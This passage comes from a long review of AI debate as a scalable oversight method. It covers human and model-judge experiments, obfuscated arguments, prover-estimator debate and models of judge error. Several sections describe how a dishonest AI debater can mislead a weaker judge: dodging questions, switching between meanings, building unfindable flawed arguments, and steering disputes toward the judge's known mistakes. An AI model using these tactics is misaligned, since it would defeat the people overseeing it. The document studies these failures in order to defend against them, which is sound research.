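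It is debatable how closely this resembles an expertise gap. The participants were not specialists, but they could have answered most of the questions with facts from a short search, and few questions required difficult concepts or long chains of reasoning. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their task is structurally simple and that no domain experts checked the statements. The experiment shows that debate can help people who lack facts and have no independent source for them, but we can infer less from it about people who could not understand the evidence if they had it.

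### Law, medicine and an invented language

Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment came closer to testing an expertise gap because it used specialised exam questions, but participants chatted with a model instead of hearing a debate. They got 57% right unaided and 75% with the model, still well below the 90% that the benchmark's creators estimated for experts. The model alone got 57% when simply asked and 66% with more elaborate prompting. On the timed questions about stories, people alone got 49%, the model at its best got 67%, and people using the model got 77%.

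People seemed to add something the model lacked. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest that on the exam questions this was often knowledge rather than skill at catching the model's errors. Someone can score higher than either they or the model would alone by answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could raise scores. Suppose people knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. With four options per question, they would score 57%, as Bowman and colleagues' participants did. If they instead kept the answers they knew and accepted the model's answers to the other questions, and the model was right on 57% of those, they would score about 76%. That is almost exactly the result Bowman and colleagues reported, and people could reach it without catching any of the model's mistakes.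 The score would be lower if the model was also less accurate on the questions people didn't know.

Recchia and colleagues found indirect signs of this strategy when they reanalysed the conversations. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and the difference was larger in a repeat of the experiment. If questioning the model exposed its errors, we might expect longer conversations to produce more right answers. But hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, and the pattern did not appear for questions about stories. The reanalysis makes deference a plausible explanation for part of the gain, but cannot show how much. Any part that comes from human knowledge will shrink as models learn more of what people know.

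For their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer unaided. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two options. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. It answered three-quarters of the questions correctly.

In the first experiment, 192 people questioned the model as they liked. Half of them first read its arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. Average accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting the model's answer every time would have given 75%. People who had read both arguments scored 73%, and the others scored 69%. Recchia and colleagues had predicted that reading the arguments would improve accuracy more, but they found no reliable evidence that it did.

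The two arguments did help on the questions the model got wrong. Oversight is most valuable on such questions, so this is the most promising result for debate in the study, although the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern with model judges in 2024, but in their experiments hearing an opponent also made judges less accurate when the first model was right. Recchia and colleagues did not find that drop in accuracy with human judges.

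Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer despite the model's wrong one. In 20 of them, the model had changed its answer and argued for the right one. In 40, the participant had got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies to different questions, or both. People without expertise can therefore catch some errors, but looking for contradictions would fail against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deception.

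In the second experiment, people had more time and could use outside sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. Participants read a written answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. For one question, they had to choose between two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The translations differed by a single word. Half the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look up, such as the exact meaning of each of the two words.

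The list made no difference overall: participants who had it scored 73% and those without it 74%. Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when the answer was wrong and participants earned a bonus for each correct verdict. Ten others did the research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The group was very small, but this result raises the possibility that some people judge better before they see the model's answer.

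Neither experiment tested a full debate. The first gave participants one round of arguments with no rebuttals, and the second had no opponent. Subject experts also thought only about 40% of the suggested research questions were likely to be useful. The results are stronger evidence that simple forms of help fail than that debate would fail.

Open consultancy is a harder standard for debate to beat than ordinary consultancy. In ordinary consultancy, the adviser is assigned an answer to defend, so a judge who always believes the adviser will be right only 50% of the time. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend, so the same judge will be as accurate as the adviser. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. The experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro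 and colleagues don't fill this gap, because they assigned their single advisers a side.

The fairer comparison depends on which failure debate is meant to prevent. Open consultancy is a realistic alternative if the model is usually honest and makes occasional mistakes. Ordinary consultancy better represents the danger if the model has learned to mislead people on questions they cannot check. In that case, a high average score under open consultancy would not be very reassuring, because the judge would be trusting the model on the very questions where it misleads.

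### Model judges and the critic's advantage

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a weaker model as the judge. Elasky and colleagues did this to learn when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and the weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

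Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models. In three pairs, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. These judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. Debate made no difference in the other two pairs.

The successful pairs met what can be called the critic-advantage condition, which has two parts:

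- The critic is better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer.
- The judge uses the critique to check the answer, instead of treating it as testimony to summarise.

In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after hearing the critic. One of these judges had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% after debate. Both parts of the condition held in the successful pairs and both failed in the others, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributes. Elasky and colleagues treat the condition as a hypothesis because five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

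If it applies to people, the first part should be easy to meet when the judge is a layperson and the critic is a capable model, but the second part is harder. A programmer can run the input on which a critic says the code will fail, but someone who cannot read a contract clause can only decide whether a critic of it sounds right. In this experiment, the critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the benefit and further rebuttals changed almost nothing, so more rounds may do little for a judge who cannot use the first criticism.

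Carro and colleagues gave their science debates to eight models and got mixed results. When the models judged without any assigned beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%, which suggests that debate can confuse a weak judge that would have done reasonably well without it.

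Most of these models had probably been trained on the relevant facts, so they were poor substitutes for people who didn't know them. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to adopt true or false beliefs about each topic, which lowered their average starting accuracy to about 50%. The results remained mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50% to 60%, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. A model told to hold a false belief still has the knowledge and may stick to its wrong answer because it was instructed to, so its failure to change its answer is weak evidence about what a person would do.

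Models and people may make different mistakes even when they are equally accurate. In Rahman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o judged 69.8% of the COVID-19 claims correctly after a debate and people judged 70.1% correctly, but they gave the same verdict only 67.9% of the time. Two judges with those scores would agree 58% of the time if their mistakes were independent, so GPT-4o made some of the same mistakes as people but also many different ones. Giving it a human participant's demographic details and beliefs raised its accuracy to as much as 78.5% but did not bring its verdicts closer to people's.

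Researchers can therefore use a weak model in place of a human judge in early tests, for example to check whether a critic provides information that a judge could use, or to choose which version of a method to test with people. These early tests cannot show how accurate people would be, or which false arguments would persuade them.

### The experiments compared

The figures are percentages of correct verdicts unless the table gives another measure. The rows are ordered roughly from experiments that hid information from the judges to experiments whose judges lacked expertise, and those that used only model judges come last.

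| Study | What the judge lacked | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues (2022) | Information from a story | Judging without a debate | No improvement after one or two turns |
| Michael and colleagues | A hidden story, with verified quotations | Consultancy | 84% after debate, 74% after consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | A hidden story | Consultancy | 88% after debate; accuracy fell as single advisers grew stronger |
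| Rahman and colleagues | Familiarity with COVID-19 research | Accuracy beforehand; consultancy | Debate: 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy: 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, people | Facts about unfamiliar science | Accuracy beforehand; consultancy | Debate: 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy: 51.3% to 48.8% |
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | Specialised knowledge | People alone; model alone | 75% with a model to chat to, 57% for people alone, 66% for the model at its best; no debate |
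| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Training in law, medicine or Lojban | Questioning the model without seeing both arguments | 73% with both arguments, 69% without, 75% for the model alone |
| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | The same, with online research allowed | Open consultancy | 73% with suggested research questions, 74% without, 75% for the model alone; no debate |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Varied by task; model judges | Consultancy; the judge's own answer | No consistent gain over the judge's own answer when nothing was hidden |
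| Carro and colleagues, models | Often little, since the models probably knew the facts | Accuracy beforehand | From a gain of 5 points (GPT-5.2) to a loss of 25 (Gemma-3-4B) without assigned beliefs |
| Elasky and colleagues | Skill at code and logic puzzles; model judges | Open consultancy | Gains of 7 to 16 points on a balanced score in three of five model pairs, none in the other two |

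## What happens when the judge cannot verify a subquestion?

A subquestion can be very small and still use a concept that the judge does not understand. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* how researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019, when they began testing debate on physics puzzles. People played both the honest and the dishonest debater, and the judge knew less physics than either.

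### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

The puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics* and needed careful reasoning but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water, and the solver must say whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. It stays the same. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the meltwater fills the space that the cube took up below the surface.

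The team had also tried questions about texts that the judge could see only in short quotations. They chose the puzzles because the concepts were unfamiliar and confusing to judges, so these debates are closer to a true expertise gap than the later experiments with hidden stories.

Barnes and colleagues first had debaters exchange free-form statements of up to 350 characters, and planned to collect verdicts from large numbers of online workers. The workers rushed, so the team turned to able, motivated judges who could question the debaters and who spent about an hour on a debate, but their verdicts were still unreliable. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They set the target that high because they wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, which a small improvement over some baseline would not have shown. They were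 also trying to break debate and repair it as they went, so their work identifies ways debate can fail but does not show how common each one is.

Online workers later returned as judges after passing a screening test, which Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update*. To qualify, people had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The test selected judges who could follow an argument but did not already know the subject.

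### Evasion and structured recursion

In the free-form debates, the dishonest debater could often avoid the weak point in their case. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand the question and asked a new one. Judges struggled to keep track of which points each side had answered.

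The team responded with a stricter format. In each round, both debaters support their answers with two to four short claims and then object to parts of each other's case. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. This repeats until the judge rules on a single narrow disagreement, and that ruling decides the whole debate. The judge should assume that at least one debater is completely honest. Any claim both accept then counts as true, and the judge can look for evidence of a lie, which Barnes and colleagues consider much easier than weighing two entire cases.

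Narrowing the debate in this way let a dishonest debater make several true claims that were misleading in combination, leaving the opponent with no false claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round about which answer was better given everything in that round, so that the debaters could argue about the misleading implication next.

Uncertain claims needed another rule. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the honest debater says so, an opponent who says 99.99% will look better 98 times out of 100, so debaters who train only to win would learn to exaggerate their confidence. The revised rules instead score debaters on the probabilities they state, so they do best on average by stating what they believe.

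### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In another version of the ice puzzle, air escapes from a bubble in an iceberg floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg would sink lower, increasing its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) and making the tub overflow.

"The iceberg" can mean the ice and the air together, or only the ice. When ice fills some of the underwater space that the air used to fill, the displacement of the ice alone increases, but the displacement of the ice and air together stays the same, so the water doesn't rise. The dishonest debater could switch between the two meanings. If the opponent denied that the displacement increased, "the iceberg" meant only the ice, and if the opponent denied that the tub would overflow, it meant the ice and the air.

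The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but this did not work reliably with only 250 characters and a judge who was new to the subject. Judges could not simply punish ambiguity either, because honest debaters are also ambiguous when they have so little space.

Cross-examination was the team's repair. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from the moment when the opponent made a statement. The copy does not know which part of the argument will later come under attack, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether the displacement includes the air:

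- If the copy answers that it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from greater displacement to an overflowing tub.
- If the copy answers that it means the ice and the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking.
- If different copies disagree, or keep avoiding the question, the honest debater shows their replies to the judge.

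The experimenters could not copy a human debater the way developers can copy an AI system, so they needed substitutes. One was to go back to the original statement whenever a debater gave an unexpected answer, and replay the debate with that answer fixed. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back. Another was to bring in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

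In complexity theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. It also seemed promising in several practical examples. Cross-examination works by making the dishonest debater commit to a meaning, but the judge still has to understand what that meaning implies. In the first case above, the judge must see why more ice below the surface does not necessarily mean more water pushed aside.

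### The obfuscated-argument problem

Cross-examination also assumes that the honest debater knows what is wrong with the other side's argument. Beth Barnes found a counterexample when she played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident both streams would go equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that one stream would go farther. Playing the honest side, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

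An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a false conclusion in which neither debater can find the faulty step, even though both may know the conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a debate about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, has any prime factors smaller than itself.

The honest debater runs a quick test that shows the number has factors without finding them. To show that the test is reliable, the honest debater argues that a certain lemma is true and that, if it is, the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that there are no prime factors below X and none above it. At least one of those claims must be false, but the honest debater does not know which. Anyone who could reliably tell would be able to factor the number, which is far beyond known methods.

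In the debate about counting primes, Bob could always choose the half of the range that contained the mistake because he knew the right count for each half, but here he would have to guess. Halving the range 30 times produces about a billion small claims, and at most two are false, because the number has only two prime factors. By guessing, Bob would end up at a false claim at most about once in 500 million debates.

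A judge would find it hard to tell an obfuscated argument from a long, sound one. In both cases, one debater presents the argument and says it is unlikely to contain a flaw, while the other says it probably does but can't say where. Every step the judge checks in a sound argument will be correct, but so will almost every step in an obfuscated one. Ruling against debaters who cannot find the flaw rewards obfuscation, but giving them the benefit of the doubt lets a dishonest debater defeat any sound argument that is too long to check.

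Barnes and Christiano don't think their example about primes would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof about the test would be fairly easy to find, whereas a factor of the number would not. Failing to find a mistake is then good evidence for the proof, while failing to find a factor is little evidence that the number is prime. They found no comparable way to tell the arguments apart in the physics debates. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could produce an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied.

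### Why an expert may have no short argument

Barnes and Christiano doubt that there is always a short, clear argument for the right answer that an honest expert could give to avoid the problem. They think experts can be justifiably 90% confident in many more answers than they could prove to that standard, in a reasonable time, with steps that a layperson can check.

One reason is that experts reason with concepts that the layperson lacks. Someone who understands buoyancy can answer the ice-cube question in a sentence or two. For a judge who doesn't, the debater may have to replace the concept with a long series of claims about forces, weights and volumes. Experts also trust some concepts because they have used them on many similar problems, and they can't lay out that experience as a step-by-step argument.

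Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments for physics puzzles, and each had about 30 claims when less than half of it was filled in. The largest disagreement at the end was only between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To favour the honest side, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to expect.

The original theory avoided this problem by assuming that debaters had unlimited computing power and could always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic debaters, debate works only for a much smaller class of problems called MA, roughly those with proofs short enough for the debaters to write out in full. They would trust a larger argument only if it would take many flaws to make its conclusion wrong.

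### Can every concept be broken into checkable parts?

A more basic objection is that some concepts may not divide into parts the judge can check. Suppose a judge from 1800 had to decide whether a visitor from today made a phone call this morning. The visitor would have to establish that electricity can carry a voice, that networks connect distant cities, and much else. The judge could not verify most of this in a lifetime, and an opponent could offer the much simpler explanation that the visitor is lying.

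The usual reply is that the judge never has to understand the whole explanation, because the debate narrows to one small dispute, as it did with the primes. It might end on whether two glass rods repel each other after someone rubs them with silk, which a person in 1800 could test. Even if the full explanation had more parts than there are atoms in the universe, the judge could still decide, as long as the debate follows a single path through it. The honest debater also doesn't have to teach the true theory to defeat a simple falsehood, and can begin by pointing to one thing the falsehood gets wrong.

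This reply works well against the worry that explanations are too long, but it is less convincing about whether people could understand every concept given enough time. Its defenders suggest that minds above some threshold can, but grant that debate would fail for judges below it, as it would if dogs had to judge quantum physics. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, report a threshold for model judges, but theirs is a minimum level of skill at code, logic and maths, which is different from a limit on what a mind could ever understand.

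The reply also assumes that the honest debater knows which path to follow. With obfuscated arguments, a complete explanation can exist even when neither debater can find where the other side's case breaks down. The honest debater might also need many rounds to persuade the judge. If the accepted physics of the day were wrong, for example, a debater defending it would sound more plausible at first.

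### Judging one step at a time

If neither debater can find the flaw, people could instead check every step. Ought (2020), a non-profit research group, tested this method, called factored evaluation, on a small scale. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was very likely to be true or very likely to be false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations to undermine each step. Each judge then saw one step on its own and estimated how likely its conclusion was to be true given the support. An argument passed only if all its steps passed.

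William Saunders and colleagues collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, which had about four steps each in their fullest form. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, factored evaluation classified 34 of the 49 claims correctly, or 69%. It accepted one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Accuracy was 65% for arguments with quotations but no subclaims, so it is unclear whether adding subclaims helped.

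Even 69% is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose how to combine the judges' estimates after seeing the data. Their best rule came close to letting the most sceptical judge decide each step. When they instead used the median estimate and required it to exceed 75%, accuracy fell to 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps and tended to believe what they read, giving most false claims an average probability above 50%.

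The researchers also examined nine false claims that passed under a less strict rule. In eight of them, judges failed to notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the excitement was about the politics. The reviewer actually admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals.

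Better rules might fix that particular problem, and the experiment was exploratory. But the judges were reading short passages about films, written in everyday English. If they missed gaps like this one, there is little reason to expect lay judges to do better on steps that involve unfamiliar physics.

Small error rates also add up. Suppose that a verdict depends on 30 independent steps, and that judges get each one right 98% of the time. The chance that they get all 30 right is:

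0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

To raise that to 90%, they would have to judge each step correctly about 99.65% of the time. If an argument passes only when every step passes, many of their errors will be rejections of true claims, because one mistaken objection is enough to reject a sound argument. In ordinary debate, errors don't compound this way when a debater can take the judge straight to the flaw, because the judge then has to get only one step right, but obfuscation prevents the debater from doing that.

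### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate is an attempt to make lying unprofitable even when nobody can find the flaw. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed it in 2025. The main theorem contained an error, which three new co-authors found and fixed in the version by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The two debaters have different jobs:

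1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward to the extent that Bob's estimate favours her answer.
2. Alice divides the claim into subclaims and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The scoring compares Bob's original probability with the one that his new estimates imply. Alice gains points if the two differ in the direction she predicted and loses points if they differ in the other direction. Bob's score is the reverse of hers.
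5. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round, where the stakes are higher.
6. In the last round, a person answers the remaining question, and the scoring compares Bob's probability with that answer.

Suppose that Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, and that one is false but neither debater knows which. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to pick one to attack and would usually choose wrongly. Here he can say that exactly one subclaim is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. This fits his view that the main claim is false, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. If she picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she will gain 0.1 points nine times out of ten, when it is true, and lose 0.9 points the rest of the time:

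0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

She does no better by saying that 90% is too high. To beat Bob, she would need to know more than he does about where the flaw is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob has some strategy like this whatever Alice does. It takes computing effort comparable to hers, provided each claim divides into only a few subclaims. On average, Alice cannot tell Bob's probabilities from the truth well enough to profit from the difference, so she earns less by lying than by answering honestly. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still favour the wrong side on some of them.

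### The stability assumption

Honest provers face the opposite danger, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every part of a sound argument. Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on 30 subclaims, all true. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which implies that the conclusion is certainly false. But the probability he gives each subclaim is only about three percentage points too low, so Alice gains very little by challenging any one of them.

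The protocol therefore needs honest arguments to be stable. Suppose that each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if:

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

An argument with a smaller ρ tolerates errors better. In the 30-step argument, ρ is 30. Suppose instead that two thirds of the studies of a drug support it, and Alice claims that most do. A sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supportive ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Here ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

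Brown-Cohen and colleagues emphasise that stability affects usefulness, not safety. A dishonest prover cannot win with an unstable argument, but an honest prover who has no stable argument will lose too. They suggest that computers could check mathematical proofs, which depend on every step, while prover-estimator debate handles claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

This leaves out much of what Barnes and Christiano were worried about. Their honest physics arguments were long, and a mistake in any of many steps could undermine them. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the announcement by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes praised the theory but said it did not solve her original examples. She had always thought the hard part was accepting honest arguments that resemble obfuscated ones, since a judge can easily avoid being fooled by rejecting both. She also thought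 the honest debaters in her experiments could plausibly have found more stable arguments by relying on independent lines of evidence.

Brown-Cohen and Irving also look to independent evidence, but ask whether a judge who receives three pieces of evidence could tell that they are independent. Goldman's novice has the same problem in telling whether experts who agree are independent of one another. It may take expertise to notice that three studies share a flawed method.

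*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol that doesn't use Bob's probabilities. Bob can respond to each of Alice's arguments either by showing that it is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or by drawing one of her subclaims at random, with weights calculated from the structure of the argument. If Alice falsely claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support her, Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of drawing a paper she has lied about. If she claims that 50 out of 99 support her, a single error could reverse the result, so he can reject the argument as too sensitive.

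This version works for the same class of stable problems, but its guarantee applies to each question rather than only on average. With d rounds, a single debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if its only access to human judgement is through questions and answers. Cleverer rules alone are therefore unlikely to remove the restriction to stable arguments.

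### Tests of the protocol and the last human answer

There appears to be no published test of prover-estimator debate with human judges. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that artificial agents trained on such games did not learn the honest behaviour that the theory predicts. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and others settled into strategies that conveyed no useful information. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that Bob has a good strategy but not that ordinary training will find it. In the comments on the 2025 announcement, Irving hoped for more experiments with people. Barnes wanted such experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply, and to test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably instead of whether it beats a baseline.

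Such experiments would also have to test whether the judge's final answer is correct, because both protocols treat whatever a person says about the leaf question as the truth. Suppose the iceberg debate comes down to whether a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and the judge believes that only the object's size matters. The judge will rule against the honest debater, and the scoring will reward the dishonest one. Bob's careful probabilities cannot prevent this, because the scoring compares them with the judge's mistaken answer.

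Even occasional mistakes by the judge can matter when the protocol relies on many repeated debates. In Li and colleagues' version, a three-round debate with a ρ of 4 would have at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, so about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. But if the judge got 2% of leaf questions wrong at random, an honest Alice would lose about four of those 190 debates, while a dishonest one might lose only about seven. A single loss would no longer show that Alice had lied, and telling an honest Alice from a dishonest one would take many more debates.

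More debates would not help if judges kept making the same mistake. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists good human input as a separate requirement from a solution to obfuscated arguments. In the comments on the 2025 announcement, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always found claims with a negative tone less probable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, so she could exploit the bias, and Bob would have to contradict either the judge or himself. Irving agreed that systematic bias could make the underlying human judgements unsafe before the rules of the debate came into play, but thought some protocols might withstand some kinds of bias.

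## How many mistakes by the judge can an oversight method absorb?

All judges make mistakes, so a usable oversight method has to reach the right conclusion even when the judge gets some answers wrong. Systematic errors are the hardest to absorb, because debaters can learn which mistakes the judge tends to make and lead the judge into them.

### The judge as an oracle

Most proofs about debate treat the human judge as an oracle that answers any question it receives. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) give the example of training a language model to write contracts. Every passage has to be correct, because a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, and they take human judgement to define what "correct" means. But experts can't read an entire contract each time the model needs feedback. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that with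 two competing debaters, people only have to answer a fixed number of questions, however long the contract is, as long as people could have verified the whole argument step by step.

It is hard to avoid treating human judgement as a black box. Classic results in complexity theory show how to verify very hard computations with one untrusted prover and no opponent, but only with access to the inner workings of the computation. Li and colleagues point out that using these results here would mean reading the code behind human judgement.

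The oracle's answers define what is correct, so its mistakes count as the truth, as the judge's did in the iceberg debate. In one of the 2023 examples, a debater reviews research on caffeine and learning and must estimate how likely people are to say that a particular study has a clear methodological flaw. If the estimate is 75% and the opponent disputes it, the question goes to human raters, and the debater wins if about three quarters of them see a flaw. Suppose that the study is sound, but 90% of raters mistake an unfamiliar statistical method for a flaw. A debater who insists that the study is sound will then lose to one who answers "90%". The theorem still holds, but the debate has only established the raters' opinion.

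Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a human oracle is likely to be flawed in practice. They leave open whether debate still works when the oracle answers some questions wrongly.

### How little the judge has to read

A judge may need to look at very little of a debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to be sure of the right verdict. Suppose that Alice's answer rests on a calculation with about a million elementary steps, each of which combines two earlier values:

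1. Alice writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob accepts the calculation or gives the number of one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that number, looks up the step's result and its two inputs, and checks whether they match.

For a calculation with m steps, the judge reads at most:

log₂(m) + 3

For a million steps, the judge needs about 23 bits, 20 of which only tell the judge where to look. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that essentially every problem debate can solve needs only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. They estimate around 20 bits for an input of a million bits.

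This saves the judge a great deal of time but does not protect against the judge's own mistakes. The proof assumes that the judge never errs and that Bob can find any false step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they have not solved the problems of handling real human judgements and debaters with limited computing power.

### Redundancy against random errors

The obvious way to guard against a judge's mistakes is to ask more judges. If five judges are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority will be right 99% of the time. Like agreement between experts, the extra votes don't help on questions that nearly everyone gets wrong.

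An argument can also have redundancy built into it. For judges whose answers vary, the 2023 proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues requires a limit, K, on how far small changes in people's answers can shift the conclusion:

change in P(conclusion) ≤ K × largest change in P(any one answer)

If K is 2 and the probability of each answer changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion changes by at most two points. Like ρ in prover-estimator debate, K can be large when an argument depends on every step, and the number of human answers the protocol needs grows with K². Even when K is 1, the published version requires millions of ratings of a single disputed step, although the number doesn't have to be small to prove that it stays fixed.

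In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use redundancy to remove the need for an opponent. They call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the human answers in it never changes the result. A single AI system reports the answers it relied on, and the verifier puts a random sample of the same questions to people. If the computation is robust to changes in 1% of the answers, the system must falsify more than 1% of them to reach a false result, and about 300 random checks would catch at least one false answer 95% of the time.

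Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works for slips and misreadings but not for a misconception that most people share, because the spot checks compare the system's answers with people's answers rather than with the truth.

### A judge who is wrong about a fraction ε of questions

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a way to allow for systematic error. He models the judge as a function:

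H: X → ΔY

Here X is the set of possible questions, Y is the set of possible answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. The model uses distributions because people do not always give the same answer to the same question. Irving then assumes that the judge is not wrong too often:

P(H is wrong about x) ≤ ε, when x is a random question from μ

The distribution μ describes how often each question comes up. Nobody has to know which questions the judge gets wrong.

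Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. One new rule lets Bob pick a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate reaches one of these questions, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite 100 answers. Alice claims that most of 300 studies support a treatment, and each study has its own question among the 10,000. If the judge would agree with her about 270 studies, Bob can reverse 100 of those answers and she still has 170, which is a majority. If the judge would agree about only 230, Bob can defeat her by reversing 80, which leaves her with 150, only half of the studies.

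The rule works because, if ε is at least the judge's true error rate, the judge's real mistakes are one of the sets that Bob could have picked. If Alice's argument survives every possible choice, it would also survive if someone corrected all the real mistakes. When both debaters play perfectly, a win for Alice therefore shows that her conclusion does not depend on the judge's errors. A win for Bob shows much less, since many true statements may have no argument this robust.

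Bob could not list every question whose answer he wants to overwrite, so Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff. Whenever the judge is about to answer a question, the debaters ask Cliff whether Bob may overwrite the answer. Cliff starts afresh each time, so he cannot adapt to the debate. To enforce the limit, the organisers ask Cliff about a random sample of questions from μ and check that he allows overwriting on no more than a fraction ε of them. Irving is unsure how well this would work, because Cliff would have to think through a great deal in advance. His result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

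### Steering disputes towards the judge's errors

A low error rate can be misleading if debaters influence which questions the judge has to answer. Suppose again that the judge is wrong about 100 of 10,000 ordinary questions. Testing the judge on a random sample would give an error rate of about 1%. But if debaters steer every dispute to one of those 100 questions, the judge will be wrong every time.

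Even if the debaters steer only one dispute in ten to a question the judge gets wrong, and the rest land on questions at random, the judge will be wrong about 11% of the time.

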